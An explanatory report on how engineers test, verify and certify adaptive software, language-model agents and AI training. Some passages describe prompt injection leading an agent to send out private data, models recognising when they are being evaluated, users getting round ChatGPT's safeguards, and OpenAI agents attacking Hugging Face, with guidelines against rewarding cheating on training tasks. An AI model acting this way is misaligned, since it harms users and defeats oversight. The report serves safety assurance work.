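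The weighted method suits a car that engineers tested in rain 10% of the time but will use in rain 50% of the time. The engineers count each rainy test five times as heavily as they would without weighting, and each dry test a little over half as heavily. This works only if the network makes the same errors in rain as it did in testing. Weighting can correct for a change in how often it rains, but not for an update to the network, which may change those errors.

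The adaptive method needs no assumption about how conditions change. After each prediction, it adjusts the failure probability used for the next limit:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here eₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded the limit and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers δₜ by 0.0095, which raises the next limit. Each success increases δₜ by 0.0005, so 19 successes cancel one miss. In the long run, the share of misses approaches 5%, even if the system keeps changing.

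This long-run average allows several misses in a row. If δₜ starts at 0.05, six consecutive misses push it below zero, and the limit becomes infinite. A seventh miss is then impossible, but only because no error can exceed an infinite limit. An aircraft that leaves the taxiway after three bad estimates needs protection before the sixth miss.

### Testing adaptive software in practice

Engineers do much of their testing in simulation, where they can repeat dangerous situations cheaply. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a follow-up to their 1993 paper, that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts about the test equipment and the program that judges the results then matter more than the number of tests. If that program can't recognise one kind of failure, it will miss it however many tests are run. Language models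 raise a further doubt because they may behave differently when they are tested.

Most random simulations are uneventful, so testers often generate difficult scenarios deliberately. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the car on one trip in 100,000. If engineers simulate 3,000 such trips without a failure, they can say that the car fails on at most 0.1% of them, or one trip in 100 million overall. They could repeat these tests after every update. But the claim covers only this kind of failure, and it depends on the estimate of how often pedestrians step out and on how realistically the simulated pedestrians behave.

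Coverage measures show which parts of a system the tests have exercised. A program with 20 on/off features has about a million configurations, but eight well-chosen tests can cover every combination of settings for every pair of features. These tests are an efficient way to find faults that involve two features, but they don't give a probability of failure. Measures based on lines of code reveal little about a neural network, which runs much the same code for every input. Araujo's review also found a lack of measures specific to robotics.

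Tests can also become outdated as the system changes. *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems* proposes "scenario coevolution", in which the test suite and the system develop together in competition. For the web service, a search program could look for load curves that push the service past the two-second limit, the learner could train on them, and the program could then look for harder ones. A fixed set of curves would be less useful, because the learner might do well on those and badly on others.

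The results of such a search are not a random sample, so engineers can't apply the 3/n rule to them. A failure rate of 20% on the hardest curves doesn't mean that 20% of customers' requests fail. If the learner has trained on a test, its passing that test is also weak evidence about new situations. Engineers who want to make a statistical claim need a separate set of random tests that neither the learner nor the search program has used.

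Some tests are possible only once the system is in use. Runtime testing means running tests in the final environment, during deployment or service. A runtime test supplies its own inputs, whereas a monitor only observes those that arrive. For example, after the web service changes a component, it could send itself a large test order before passing real orders to that component. It would need to keep the test order from reaching the warehouse and leave enough capacity for customers.

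Researchers who surveyed 43 studies in this field argue that traditional testing is no longer adequate for systems that adapt dynamically, because developers can't know in advance all the ways in which the structure and behaviour will change. The studies covered traditional methods, such as regression testing (checking that a change hasn't broken something that used to work), and runtime verification. Testing during operation gives engineers evidence about the current version in its real setting, but the 3/n rule still applies. If there is time for only 30 tests between updates, they can show only that the failure probability is below about 10%.

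Results from real operation can also be hard to interpret. Salako and Muhammad describe a monitor that can override a car's plan. If the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, that doesn't show braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, often in simulation. The records may also show that the monitor made a mistake without showing whether it braked needlessly or failed to brake. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors can draw dangerously optimistic conclusions from such incomplete records, even when they try to be cautious.

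### Are statistical claims the right aim?

Lindemann and colleagues argue for statistical methods because these work on any network and can account for random noise, while exact verification becomes too slow for complex systems. In return, they give up sound proofs and accept results that hold with a chosen probability.

Engineers can collect samples from an open environment, such as a city street, without a complete model of it, which gives statistical testing an advantage over proof. But a statistical claim still depends on the assumption that future conditions will resemble the sample, just as a proof depends on the assumption that the model is accurate. The more open the environment is, the harder it is to justify either assumption.

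The opposing argument is that statistics can't demonstrate the required failure rates. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini described practitioners they respected who rejected any use of failure probabilities for design faults, believing that it wasted resources and encouraged self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed, because claims about safety are uncertain whether or not anyone quantifies the uncertainty. They thought it was useful to know if a calculation showed that engineers had little reason for confidence before deployment.

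They also denied having set a universal limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case. Even a modest claim can be useful in some applications, such as robotic surgery, where Littlewood and Strigini note that human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately reliable robot could reduce the risk.

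Proofs are uncertain too. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Without such data, an engineer can't say that a proof keeps the failure rate below one per billion hours.

The case against relying on statistics is therefore strongest for systems that act continuously and must almost never fail, but for adaptive systems it also applies to much less demanding targets. Supporting a failure rate of one in a thousand takes only 3,000 runs, but a system that updates every 1,000 runs never completes 3,000 on one version. Engineers can reduce this problem by keeping the safety-critical part separate and simple, as Littlewood and Strigini recommend. For example, they can accumulate evidence about a braking monitor that never changes while the learner it monitors adapts. But the learner's updates also change which situations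 the monitor has to handle, so engineers need to check after an update whether the evidence still applies.

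## What can be proved about agents built on language models?

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. An agent is a program that runs such a model repeatedly and carries out the tool calls the model outputs. The online shop, for example, might use an agent to answer customers' emails. The agent can look up orders, pay refunds and send messages. It keeps notes on past conversations, and every few months the company installs a retrained model.

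### The six conditions for an agent

Many properties people want from an agent, such as honesty, have no agreed formal statement. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, which is precise but isn't what most people mean by honesty. An agent that repeats a wrong delivery date entered by the warehouse makes a false claim without being dishonest. If the order record shows that a parcel is lost and the agent tells the customer "most parcels arrive within two days", the claim is true but misleading. A narrower property, such as "the agent never refunds more than the customer paid", is much easier to state.

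A language model with fixed weights is a well-defined function from a sequence of tokens to a list of probabilities, and the agent's tools are ordinary programs, so semantics are not the main difficulty. It is harder to show that the running system matches this description, because rounding causes the same problems as in smaller networks. A shop that rents its model from another company also may not control the hardware or software that runs it.

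The environment is open because anyone can send the agent an email. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a user asking an agent to summarise a supplier's document. If the document contains hidden instructions, the agent may follow them and send out the user's private data. A proof that this never happens would have to cover every text the agent might read. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible texts of just ten tokens.

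Retraining a language model does not preserve what was proved about it, as with other networks. An agent's notes also become part of the text the model reads, so a proof about the model's response to one particular text may no longer apply after the next conversation, even if the weights stay the same.

### Results about the models themselves

No sound method exists at this scale either. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that constraint solvers and abstract interpretation (which includes interval bounds) so far work only on small networks. It adds that most defences for language models have no provable guarantees, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a model to behave as people prefer. The paper also predicts that researchers will eventually verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters.

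Memory is one obstacle. Standard tools for computing linear bounds keep a network's weights, and the coefficients of the bounds, on a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, divided this work between two processors. On a network with about a billion weights, the peak memory on each fell from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. That network had as many weights as a small language model, but only one hidden layer. On a network with six layers of 256 units, the same method gave bounds that were off by about 750 or more. These bounds were still sound, but would rarely be tight enough to prove anything useful. A version that divides only the stored weights left the bounds unchanged but saved less memory.

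Another approach is to relate language models to simpler machines that mathematicians understand. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that these correspondences could help predict what particular model designs can and cannot do.

Some results apply to current language models, but the properties are narrow. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The possible answers form a tree that branches at every token. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its branch, and the sum of these probabilities over any set of harmful answers can't exceed the true probability of harm.

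Suppose a model responds to a dangerous request with "Sorry" 99.9% of the time and "Sure" 0.1% of the time, and that a particular harmful continuation follows "Sure" with a probability of 20%. Then the probability of harm is at least 0.001 × 0.2, or 0.02%, whatever other answers the model might give. Someone who drew 1,000 random answers would have an 82% chance of missing this continuation. To find such continuations, Nazeri and colleagues compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless answers, and steer the search towards harmful ones. If the search is steered badly, the lower bound is weaker but still valid.

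However, this proves only a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer. To show that a model is safe, engineers need an upper bound, and to prove one the same way, they would have to find harmless answers that together make up almost all of the probability. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens and the model chooses between two options for each token, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. Engineers would need more than 10²⁰ answers to account for 99.9% of the probability. They can instead compute an upper bound by sampling answers, but it holds only with a chosen level of statistical confidence.

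The lower bound also depends on a program or person that labels answers as harmful, so it concerns the probability of receiving that label rather than actual harm. It applies only to one prompt and one model with fixed settings. In one example, Nazeri and colleagues found no harmful answers among their samples at one temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are, and four at a higher temperature.

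*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) includes an experiment with Gemma-4-E2B, a language model from Google. The researchers attached a small classifier to the model and trained the classifier to recognise hate speech. They computed a sound bound on how much worse its average error could be on new data than on its training data. Such a bound concerns average performance on data like the training data, and doesn't limit what the language model might write or what an agent might do with it.

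### Models that recognise tests

If a company can't prove how a language model will behave, it can test the model instead, but the model may be able to recognise the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one random example from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in it, but good test results alone can't show that it will behave the same way in real use.

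Suppose an agent breaks a rule only when its model classifies the situation as real use, and the model misclassifies one test in 50 this way. If the agent passes 3,000 tests, only about 60 of them provide evidence about its behaviour in real use. The upper limit on its failure rate is then about 5%, rather than the 0.1% it would be if all 3,000 counted. If the model classifies every test correctly, the results provide no evidence about real use. The developer usually doesn't know which case applies.

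Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give this as one reason why tests can't provide strong guarantees. They also mention ordinary failures of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months before releasing it, they write, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of the release.

A test's environment can also differ from what its designers believe. In 2026, AI developers discovered that some evaluations they thought were isolated from outside systems were not, so any safety claim that relied on isolation was based on a false assumption about the environment.

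### Gates on tool calls

Engineers can avoid most of these problems by proving properties of the tools instead of the model. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) examines simulated customer-service tasks in which an airline's rules appear only in a document that the model reads. The booking tools accept any call in the right format, so if the agent tries to cancel a reservation that the rules don't allow it to cancel, the cancellation goes through without an error message. The remedy is a deterministic gate, a small program that checks each call against the rules before the tool runs.

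For the shop, let P be the amount a customer paid for an order and R the total refunded so far. The gate allows a refund of a only if

R + a ≤ P

and then adds a to R. Since R starts at zero, it never exceeds P. As with a shield for a physical system, the proof doesn't depend on the learner, so it makes no difference whether the model recognises a test.

The proof assumes that every refund goes through the gate and that the gate handles one request at a time. Even if the model of the gate is correct, the running program may not match it. Suppose two requests to refund £60 on a £100 order arrive together. If the program checks both before it records either, R is zero in both checks and the customer gets £120.

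Some systems use a second language model to check the calls. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into deterministic gates, compares this approach with PolicyGuard, which uses a checking model. With a reimplementation of PolicyGuard, simulations took 74% longer on average, and the checking model ran 347 times in 250 airline conversations. A deterministic gate took microseconds per check and used no language model. As with the agent's own model, nobody can prove how a checking model will respond to every conversation.

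A gate that only refuses calls can leave an agent stuck. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a structured plan, which a verifier checks against the specifications before the agent calls any tool. The system then uses the plan to keep the agent to permitted steps and to guide it when a gate blocks a call. Across several benchmarks, agents using this system completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as those using the best alternatives, and never violated a policy. The lack of violations is expected if the enforcement covers every call. The improvement in completed tasks is an empirical result and may differ for other tasks.

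Policies can also change. In *ActGov* (2026), a language model proposes new rules after studying the tools, normal use and past attacks. A solver then searches for a case where the new rules would break a fixed security invariant, and the system adopts them only if none exists. Administrators also review the rules. This proves that the invariants still hold after the policy changes, but the proof covers only the policy, not the model, and only the invariants that someone has written down.

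### Permitted calls that do harm

The refund proof does not rule out the agent emptying the shop's bank account. If the shop has 2,000 recent orders of £50 each, the agent can refund all of them, and R ≤ P remains true for every order while the shop loses £100,000. Engineers can limit refunds to £1,000 a day, but the agent could still pay that money to people who falsely claim that their parcels never arrived. To block false claims, the gate would need data on where the parcels are.

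*ToolGuardian* (2026), which uses logical rules to control tool calls, acknowledges that "determinism is not the same as correctness". Its rules can be applied exactly and still leave out something important. The paper recommends testing the rules with scenarios that other people have written.

Translating a written policy into formal rules can also introduce errors. Suppose the shop's policy allows refunds "within 30 days". The translation could count from the purchase or from the delivery, and a solver will accept either. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that automates such translations. It checks that the language model hasn't invented things that the rules refer to, but this can't settle which date the shop meant. If the policy checker fails, the system blocks all actions. The paper also warns that policies that are too narrow make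 the agent so much less useful that developers turn the protection off.

Calls that are each acceptable can also cause harm in combination. The agent's job includes reading customers' addresses and sending emails, but it shouldn't email one customer's address to another. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* therefore tracks provenance, meaning which messages and tool results influenced each proposed call. A rule can then block private data from reaching an outside recipient. But anything a language model has read might influence what it writes next. To be sure of catching every leak, the monitor would have to treat all later messages as influenced by the private data, including many harmless ones.

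### Generated code with a proof

An agent that writes software can also write a proof that the software meets its specification. A small program then checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the agent. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy example in which a neural network had learned to add numbers. An automated process turned what it had learned into Python code, and the researchers used Dafny, a language with built-in verification, to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training set.

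This method suits models that keep changing, because each new program comes with its own proof. Retraining may make the agent better or worse at finding proofs, but a sound checker will still reject invalid ones.

The specification still has to be right. Suppose the specification for a program that sorts a list of prices requires only that the output be in ascending order. It is easy to prove that a program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the same prices as the input. A person can check that a specification for sorting is right, but this is much harder for a program that manages a hospital's appointments.

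### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending this approach from programs to the effects of AI systems on the world. A "guaranteed safe" system, as they define it, has three components:

1. a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
2. a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
3. a verifier, which provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

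The guarantee may be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a limit with more computation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to the history of bridges. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory has since reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

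Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers formally verified that bugs in the onboard software wouldn't make it fail, but they had no proof that it would land safely. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

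Dickson argues that the most serious threats from AI are even harder to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he says, researchers would have to simulate years of its activity in a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. They would also need detailed measurements of the body to start from. He expects these limits to hold in the near term and doubts that advances in AI will remove them soon enough.

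*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that guarantees are about a model but argues that the model need not be exact. If a model correctly predicts that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, engineers can use that limit without knowing the exact temperature. The proof about the taxiing aircraft used the same idea. The reply also recommends monitoring the system and switching to a safer backup when observations contradict the model.

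Dickson also claims that most advocates want to guarantee a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martinez Suñe replied that the proposal doesn't depend on this, and the definition by Dalrymple and colleagues supports him because it allows limits on probability. Another commenter pointed out that some proposals address much narrower questions than Dickson suggests, such as whether a DNA synthesiser can make certain pathogens. Engineers could check orders against a list of known sequences without simulating a human body, though the check wouldn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

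The main disagreement is over whether a model can be conservative enough to be sound and still precise enough to prove anything. One critic, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, asked how anyone could produce such a model of human psychology. Suppose engineers want to prove that the shop's agent never sends a message that leads someone to cause harm. A model that allows readers to react in any way is sound, but it can't be used to prove that any message is safe, even one that only gives a delivery date. Assuming that readers always react sensibly makes the proof easy, but the assumption is false. The supporters have not shown a workable model between these two.

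Software has a similar problem. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* agreed that a program could carry a proof that it behaves as its authors intended. But proving that it never triggers an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet would require a description of that server, including the bug. Steve Omohundro, another advocate of provable safety, answered Dickson with the usual reply to Rice's theorem, that engineers can design new systems so that they can be verified. His aim is to protect infrastructure, such as hardware and cryptography, from attacks by AI. That is more achievable than proving an AI system's actions are harmless, but it doesn't replace such a proof.

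Runtime monitoring seems useful even when engineers have a guarantee, because it can reveal when the world model is wrong. This is a reply to another objection, from a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, that monitoring would be pointless if engineers really had a guarantee.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas described here is a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple originally directed. ARIA started it in 2024 to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. A "gatekeeper" would verify the AI's outputs before anyone used them.

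The programme has since cancelled a plan to fund a team to train specialised AI systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. His successor, Nora Ammann, writes in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that the programme moved £18 million from that work to tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

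According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although projects already under way will finish. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* page lists another call for proposals, with a deadline of 31 October 2026 and awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team.

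The programme has thus moved towards the way of using formal methods that its critics find most convincing. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software but says that this is no substitute for work on AI safety. ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress, not to these criticisms. Dalrymple has also become less hopeful about reliable AI. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* quotes him as saying that the science needed to ensure reliability is unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure, and that the next best thing is to control and limit the harm.

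The cybersecurity projects have some precedent in HACMS, an earlier American programme that used formally verified components in real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The components withstood sustained attacks by security testers. But such proofs have required much more work for larger systems. Ammann's programme depends on AI reducing that work, which it has until the end of 2027 to demonstrate.

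## What do regulators and safety standards accept instead of proof?

Regulators approve the software in an airliner on evidence that engineers worked out what it must do, built it to match, and checked the result against those requirements. A formal proof can be part of that evidence, but regulators seldom require one. Nobody has proved that all the software in an airliner is safe, and nobody could test it for the billions of hours needed to demonstrate a failure rate of one per billion hours.

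### How regulators approve aviation software

Regulators approve aircraft software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, according to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*. The manufacturer proposes a "means of compliance", which sets out how its development work will satisfy the regulations. For software, the usual means is DO-178C, a standard that the American organisation RTCA published in 2011.

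Engineers who follow DO-178C turn the requirements for the system into high-level requirements for the software, then into more detailed ones, and then into code. They record which requirement each piece of code serves, so they can trace from requirements to code to check whether they left anything out, and from code back to requirements to check whether the program does anything that nobody asked for.

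The tests also come from the requirements, and engineers measure how thoroughly these tests exercise the code. For the most critical software, the tests must achieve modified condition/decision coverage, which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program opens an aircraft's thrust reversers if the pilot has pulled a lever and either the left or the right wheels are on the ground. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough. With the lever pulled and only the left wheels down, the reversers open. They stay shut if only the left wheels are down and the lever is not pulled, or if the lever is pulled and no wheels are down. With the lever pulled and only the right wheels down, they open.

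DO-178C doesn't require an estimate of how often the software will fail. According to Rushby's *Certifying for the Unexpected*, standards usually specify only the evidence that engineers must produce, and leave the safety claims and the argument from evidence to claims implicit. This makes it hard to judge whether the evidence serves its purpose. Rushby asks how serious errors got through such a rigorous process. In 2005, for example, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 pitched up by itself near Perth because its software used readings from a sensor that had already failed. He suggests that the process may owe some of its success to a cautious safety culture. If so, it may work less well for adaptive software, where engineers have less experience to draw on.

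### Where adaptive software does not fit

A Honeywell team under contract to NASA went through DO-178C's objectives for one adaptive flight controller. Wilkinson and colleagues report the results in their study for the FAA, which published it without adopting it as policy. They start from the problem that a learned parameter can take infinitely many values, even within a fixed range. A tester also needs to know the correct output for each test, which depends on what the controller has learned.

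The controller u = kx has both problems. If k is 1, a tester who enters a measurement of 3 should see an output of 3. In operation, k could be anything from 0 to 2, so the right output could be anything from 0 to 6.

The table gives some of the difficulties that the team identified.

| What DO-178C requires | Difficulty for the adaptive controller |
|---|---|
| Detailed requirements that preserve the system's requirements | Stability may be lost when engineers divide the requirements into smaller ones |
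| An expected result for every test | The result depends on what the controller has learned |
| Tests across the normal range of conditions | The range includes every learned state as well as every input |
| Limits on computing time and memory | The worst case is harder to find, because it may depend on the learned state |
| Coverage of the program's structure | Tests can run every line of code and still miss most learned states |

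Other objectives, such as building the program and loading it onto the flight computer, are no harder than usual. The team lacked the resources to finish its analysis, so the list of difficulties may be incomplete.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the main problem is writing correct and complete requirements, and that testing alone can't solve it. They recommend setting limits on the whole system first. The requirements should state when the controller may adapt, what range each learned parameter may take, and what happens if one leaves its range. The controller should also stop learning when its signals contain too little information, the remedy Åström proposed for Rohrs's counterexample.

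For the simple controller, one such requirement is that k stays between 0 and 2, the limit from the earlier proof. Testers then check that the program enforces this limit, perhaps by proposing gains of −0.1, 0, 2 and 2.1, instead of having to predict what the learner will do.

Wilkinson and colleagues believe that this approach needs no major change to the regulations, but they say it needs two techniques that nobody had developed. One would sort the learned states into a manageable number of groups, each made up of states that behave alike, and the other would measure how many of those groups the engineers had checked. Their conclusion is easier to accept for a flight controller, whose stability engineers can express in equations, than for a camera network.

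### Machine learning without a specification

In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe identifies this as the central difficulty. Conventional assurance depends on what he calls actionable specifications, which are precise enough for engineers to turn into a program and check. He notes that a company can collect gigabytes of bird photographs to train a classifier, but asks what would count as a specification of a hummingbird.

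Without a specification, the usual methods have little to check a system against. Testers can't say in advance how an image classifier should respond to every new photograph. They could require tests to activate every unit in the network, but Goodloe considers this easy to achieve and not very meaningful. A monitor can check whether an aircraft has left a permitted area but not whether a classifier has correctly recognised a Persian cat. Goodloe suggests that researchers verify the same few properties of networks, such as local robustness, because they have so few specifications to choose from.

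Two less conventional proposals don't provide the missing assurance. Some people hope to make networks' decisions explainable. A recording of a network's internal activity could help investigators after an accident, much as a flight recorder does, but Goodloe doubts that it improves assurance beforehand. Others propose licensing a learned component the way authorities license a pilot. An examiner could test its skills, but a human licence often also requires a minimum age and a long apprenticeship, during which candidates who can't cope with emergencies drop out. Nobody knows how to specify the equivalent for a network.

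Goodloe recommends building systems for which engineers have specifications, such as the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, since they already know how to build such a system by conventional means. In other cases, they may be able to specify safe behaviour for the components around the network, as with the braking monitor. This advice is sensible, but it leaves out most of perception, where machine learning has the clearest advantage over conventional software. For perception, Goodloe places some hope in topological data analysis, which he describes as basic research. It looks for geometric features of a dataset that a trained network ought to respect.

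### Frozen and continuing learning in aviation

Aviation authorities have started with frozen networks, which fit the existing process best. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA plans to introduce AI gradually. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods, so a manufacturer can't use it in place of a standard.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further towards binding rules. Its existing concept paper, *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them (Level 2). It is for models that developers freeze before approval.

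In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents them as a response to the EU AI Act, whose requirements it must work into aviation law. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and a second proposal planned for 2026 would apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation. In a September 2026 conference paper, EASA (2026) still described the first document as a proposal, alongside a proposed third issue of the concept paper.

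The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have also worked on a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Its first issue covers models that developers train on labelled data before deployment, so it too excludes controllers that learn in flight.

### Changes agreed in advance

Medical regulators can approve some changes to a system in advance, rather than freezing it or letting it change freely. In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes an approved device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

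The FDA's December 2024 final guidance for AI devices says a plan for changing a device should describe the changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The plan can include changes that the device makes automatically, but the device has to keep its intended use.

This kind of plan resembles a proof by induction because it limits which updates are permitted and checks each one, but the check is usually a test rather than a proof. Suppose a company that makes heart monitors may release a retrained network if the network detects at least 95% of 1,000 recorded irregular rhythms. A network that would detect only 94% in the long run has about a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the company tries 20 such networks and their errors are independent, there is about an 88% chance that at least one passes. The protocol therefore needs a limit on how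 many networks the company may try, or a fresh set of recordings for the final check.

The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Before selling such a system, the provider has to assess whether it complies with the Act. The provider has to do this again after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the first assessment did not plan for and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If the system continues to learn, changes to it and its performance don't count as substantial modifications as long as the provider determined them in advance and documented them.

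This is easy to satisfy for a controller with a fixed range of gains, but hard for a network whose future behaviour nobody can describe. The Act also requires providers of systems that continue to learn to guard against feedback loops. For example, a recruitment system that learns from a company's past choices could reinforce its own bias. In the US, the FDA reviews a change control plan, whereas under the EU Act the provider carries out the assessment itself for most of the listed high-risk uses.

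The EU's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

### What an assurance case contains

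When no standard fits, developers can write an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. If it concerns safety, it is usually called a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used such cases. Wilkinson and colleagues wanted a safety case as the first step in approving an adaptive aircraft system.

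The developers of the car with the braking monitor might claim that it won't hit a stationary obstacle on a fenced private road. They could support this with five smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| If the monitor brakes in time for its 42-metre limit, the car stops before the obstacle | A formal proof, for a speed of 20 metres per second, a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared and a check every 0.1 seconds |
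| The program applies the limit correctly | Tests traced to the requirement, or a proof about the code |
| The brakes achieve the assumed rate | Braking tests on wet and dry surfaces |
| The sensor does not overestimate the distance | 3,000 random approaches without an error |
| No obstacle appears within 42 metres | Fences along the road |

The first claim has a proof, and the second could have one. The others depend on judgement. Someone has to decide whether the wet surface in the tests was as slippery as the road will ever be, and whether the fences keep out deer. The 3,000 approaches show with 95% confidence that the sensor errs on fewer than 0.1% of approaches. If the car approaches ten obstacles a day, an error rate just under 0.1% would still mean three or four errors a year, and no calculation can settle whether that is acceptable.

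The case is also incomplete. The proof assumes that the car never exceeds 20 metres per second, but none of the other claims show this. At 25 metres per second, the car would need 62.5 metres to stop. A less obvious omission is that the braking tests may have taken place on level ground, and a car takes longer to stop downhill.

For an adaptive system, the structure helps engineers see what an update affects. If they retrain the network that estimates distance, they have to repeat the 3,000 approaches, but the proof about stopping still holds. ENTRUST updates part of its assurance case automatically.

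### Safety cases for AI training

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced AI systems be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and suggested safety cases as one way to do this. OpenAI took up the idea after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, should be required before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called a safety case an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

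The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the accompanying guidelines. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its training tasks and should track how often it recognises that it is being tested. They should also keep tamper-proof records of its actions and use a monitor that can automatically pause a run. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment.

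These are mostly practices, so Rushby's criticism of standards also applies to them. A list of good practices doesn't state what the developer claims about the model or why the practices are enough to support that claim. Training also changes the model at every step, so evidence from the start of a run may no longer apply at the end. OpenAI at least recognises this problem by requiring documentation before a run continues.

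thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a commentary on these events, was unsure that the plan would be enough but considered it far better than existing practice if OpenAI carried it out in full. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes. It also described a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to the public.

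### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret doubtful evidence in its favour. She preferred the older practice of looking for ways the system could cause an accident.

The loss of a British military aircraft gives her objection some support. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They missed the design flaws that led to the fire.

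A standard such as DO-178C gives some protection against this bias, because other people decided beforehand what evidence the developers must produce. A safety case gives its writers more freedom to choose the evidence, and there is no settled list of required evidence for adaptive systems.

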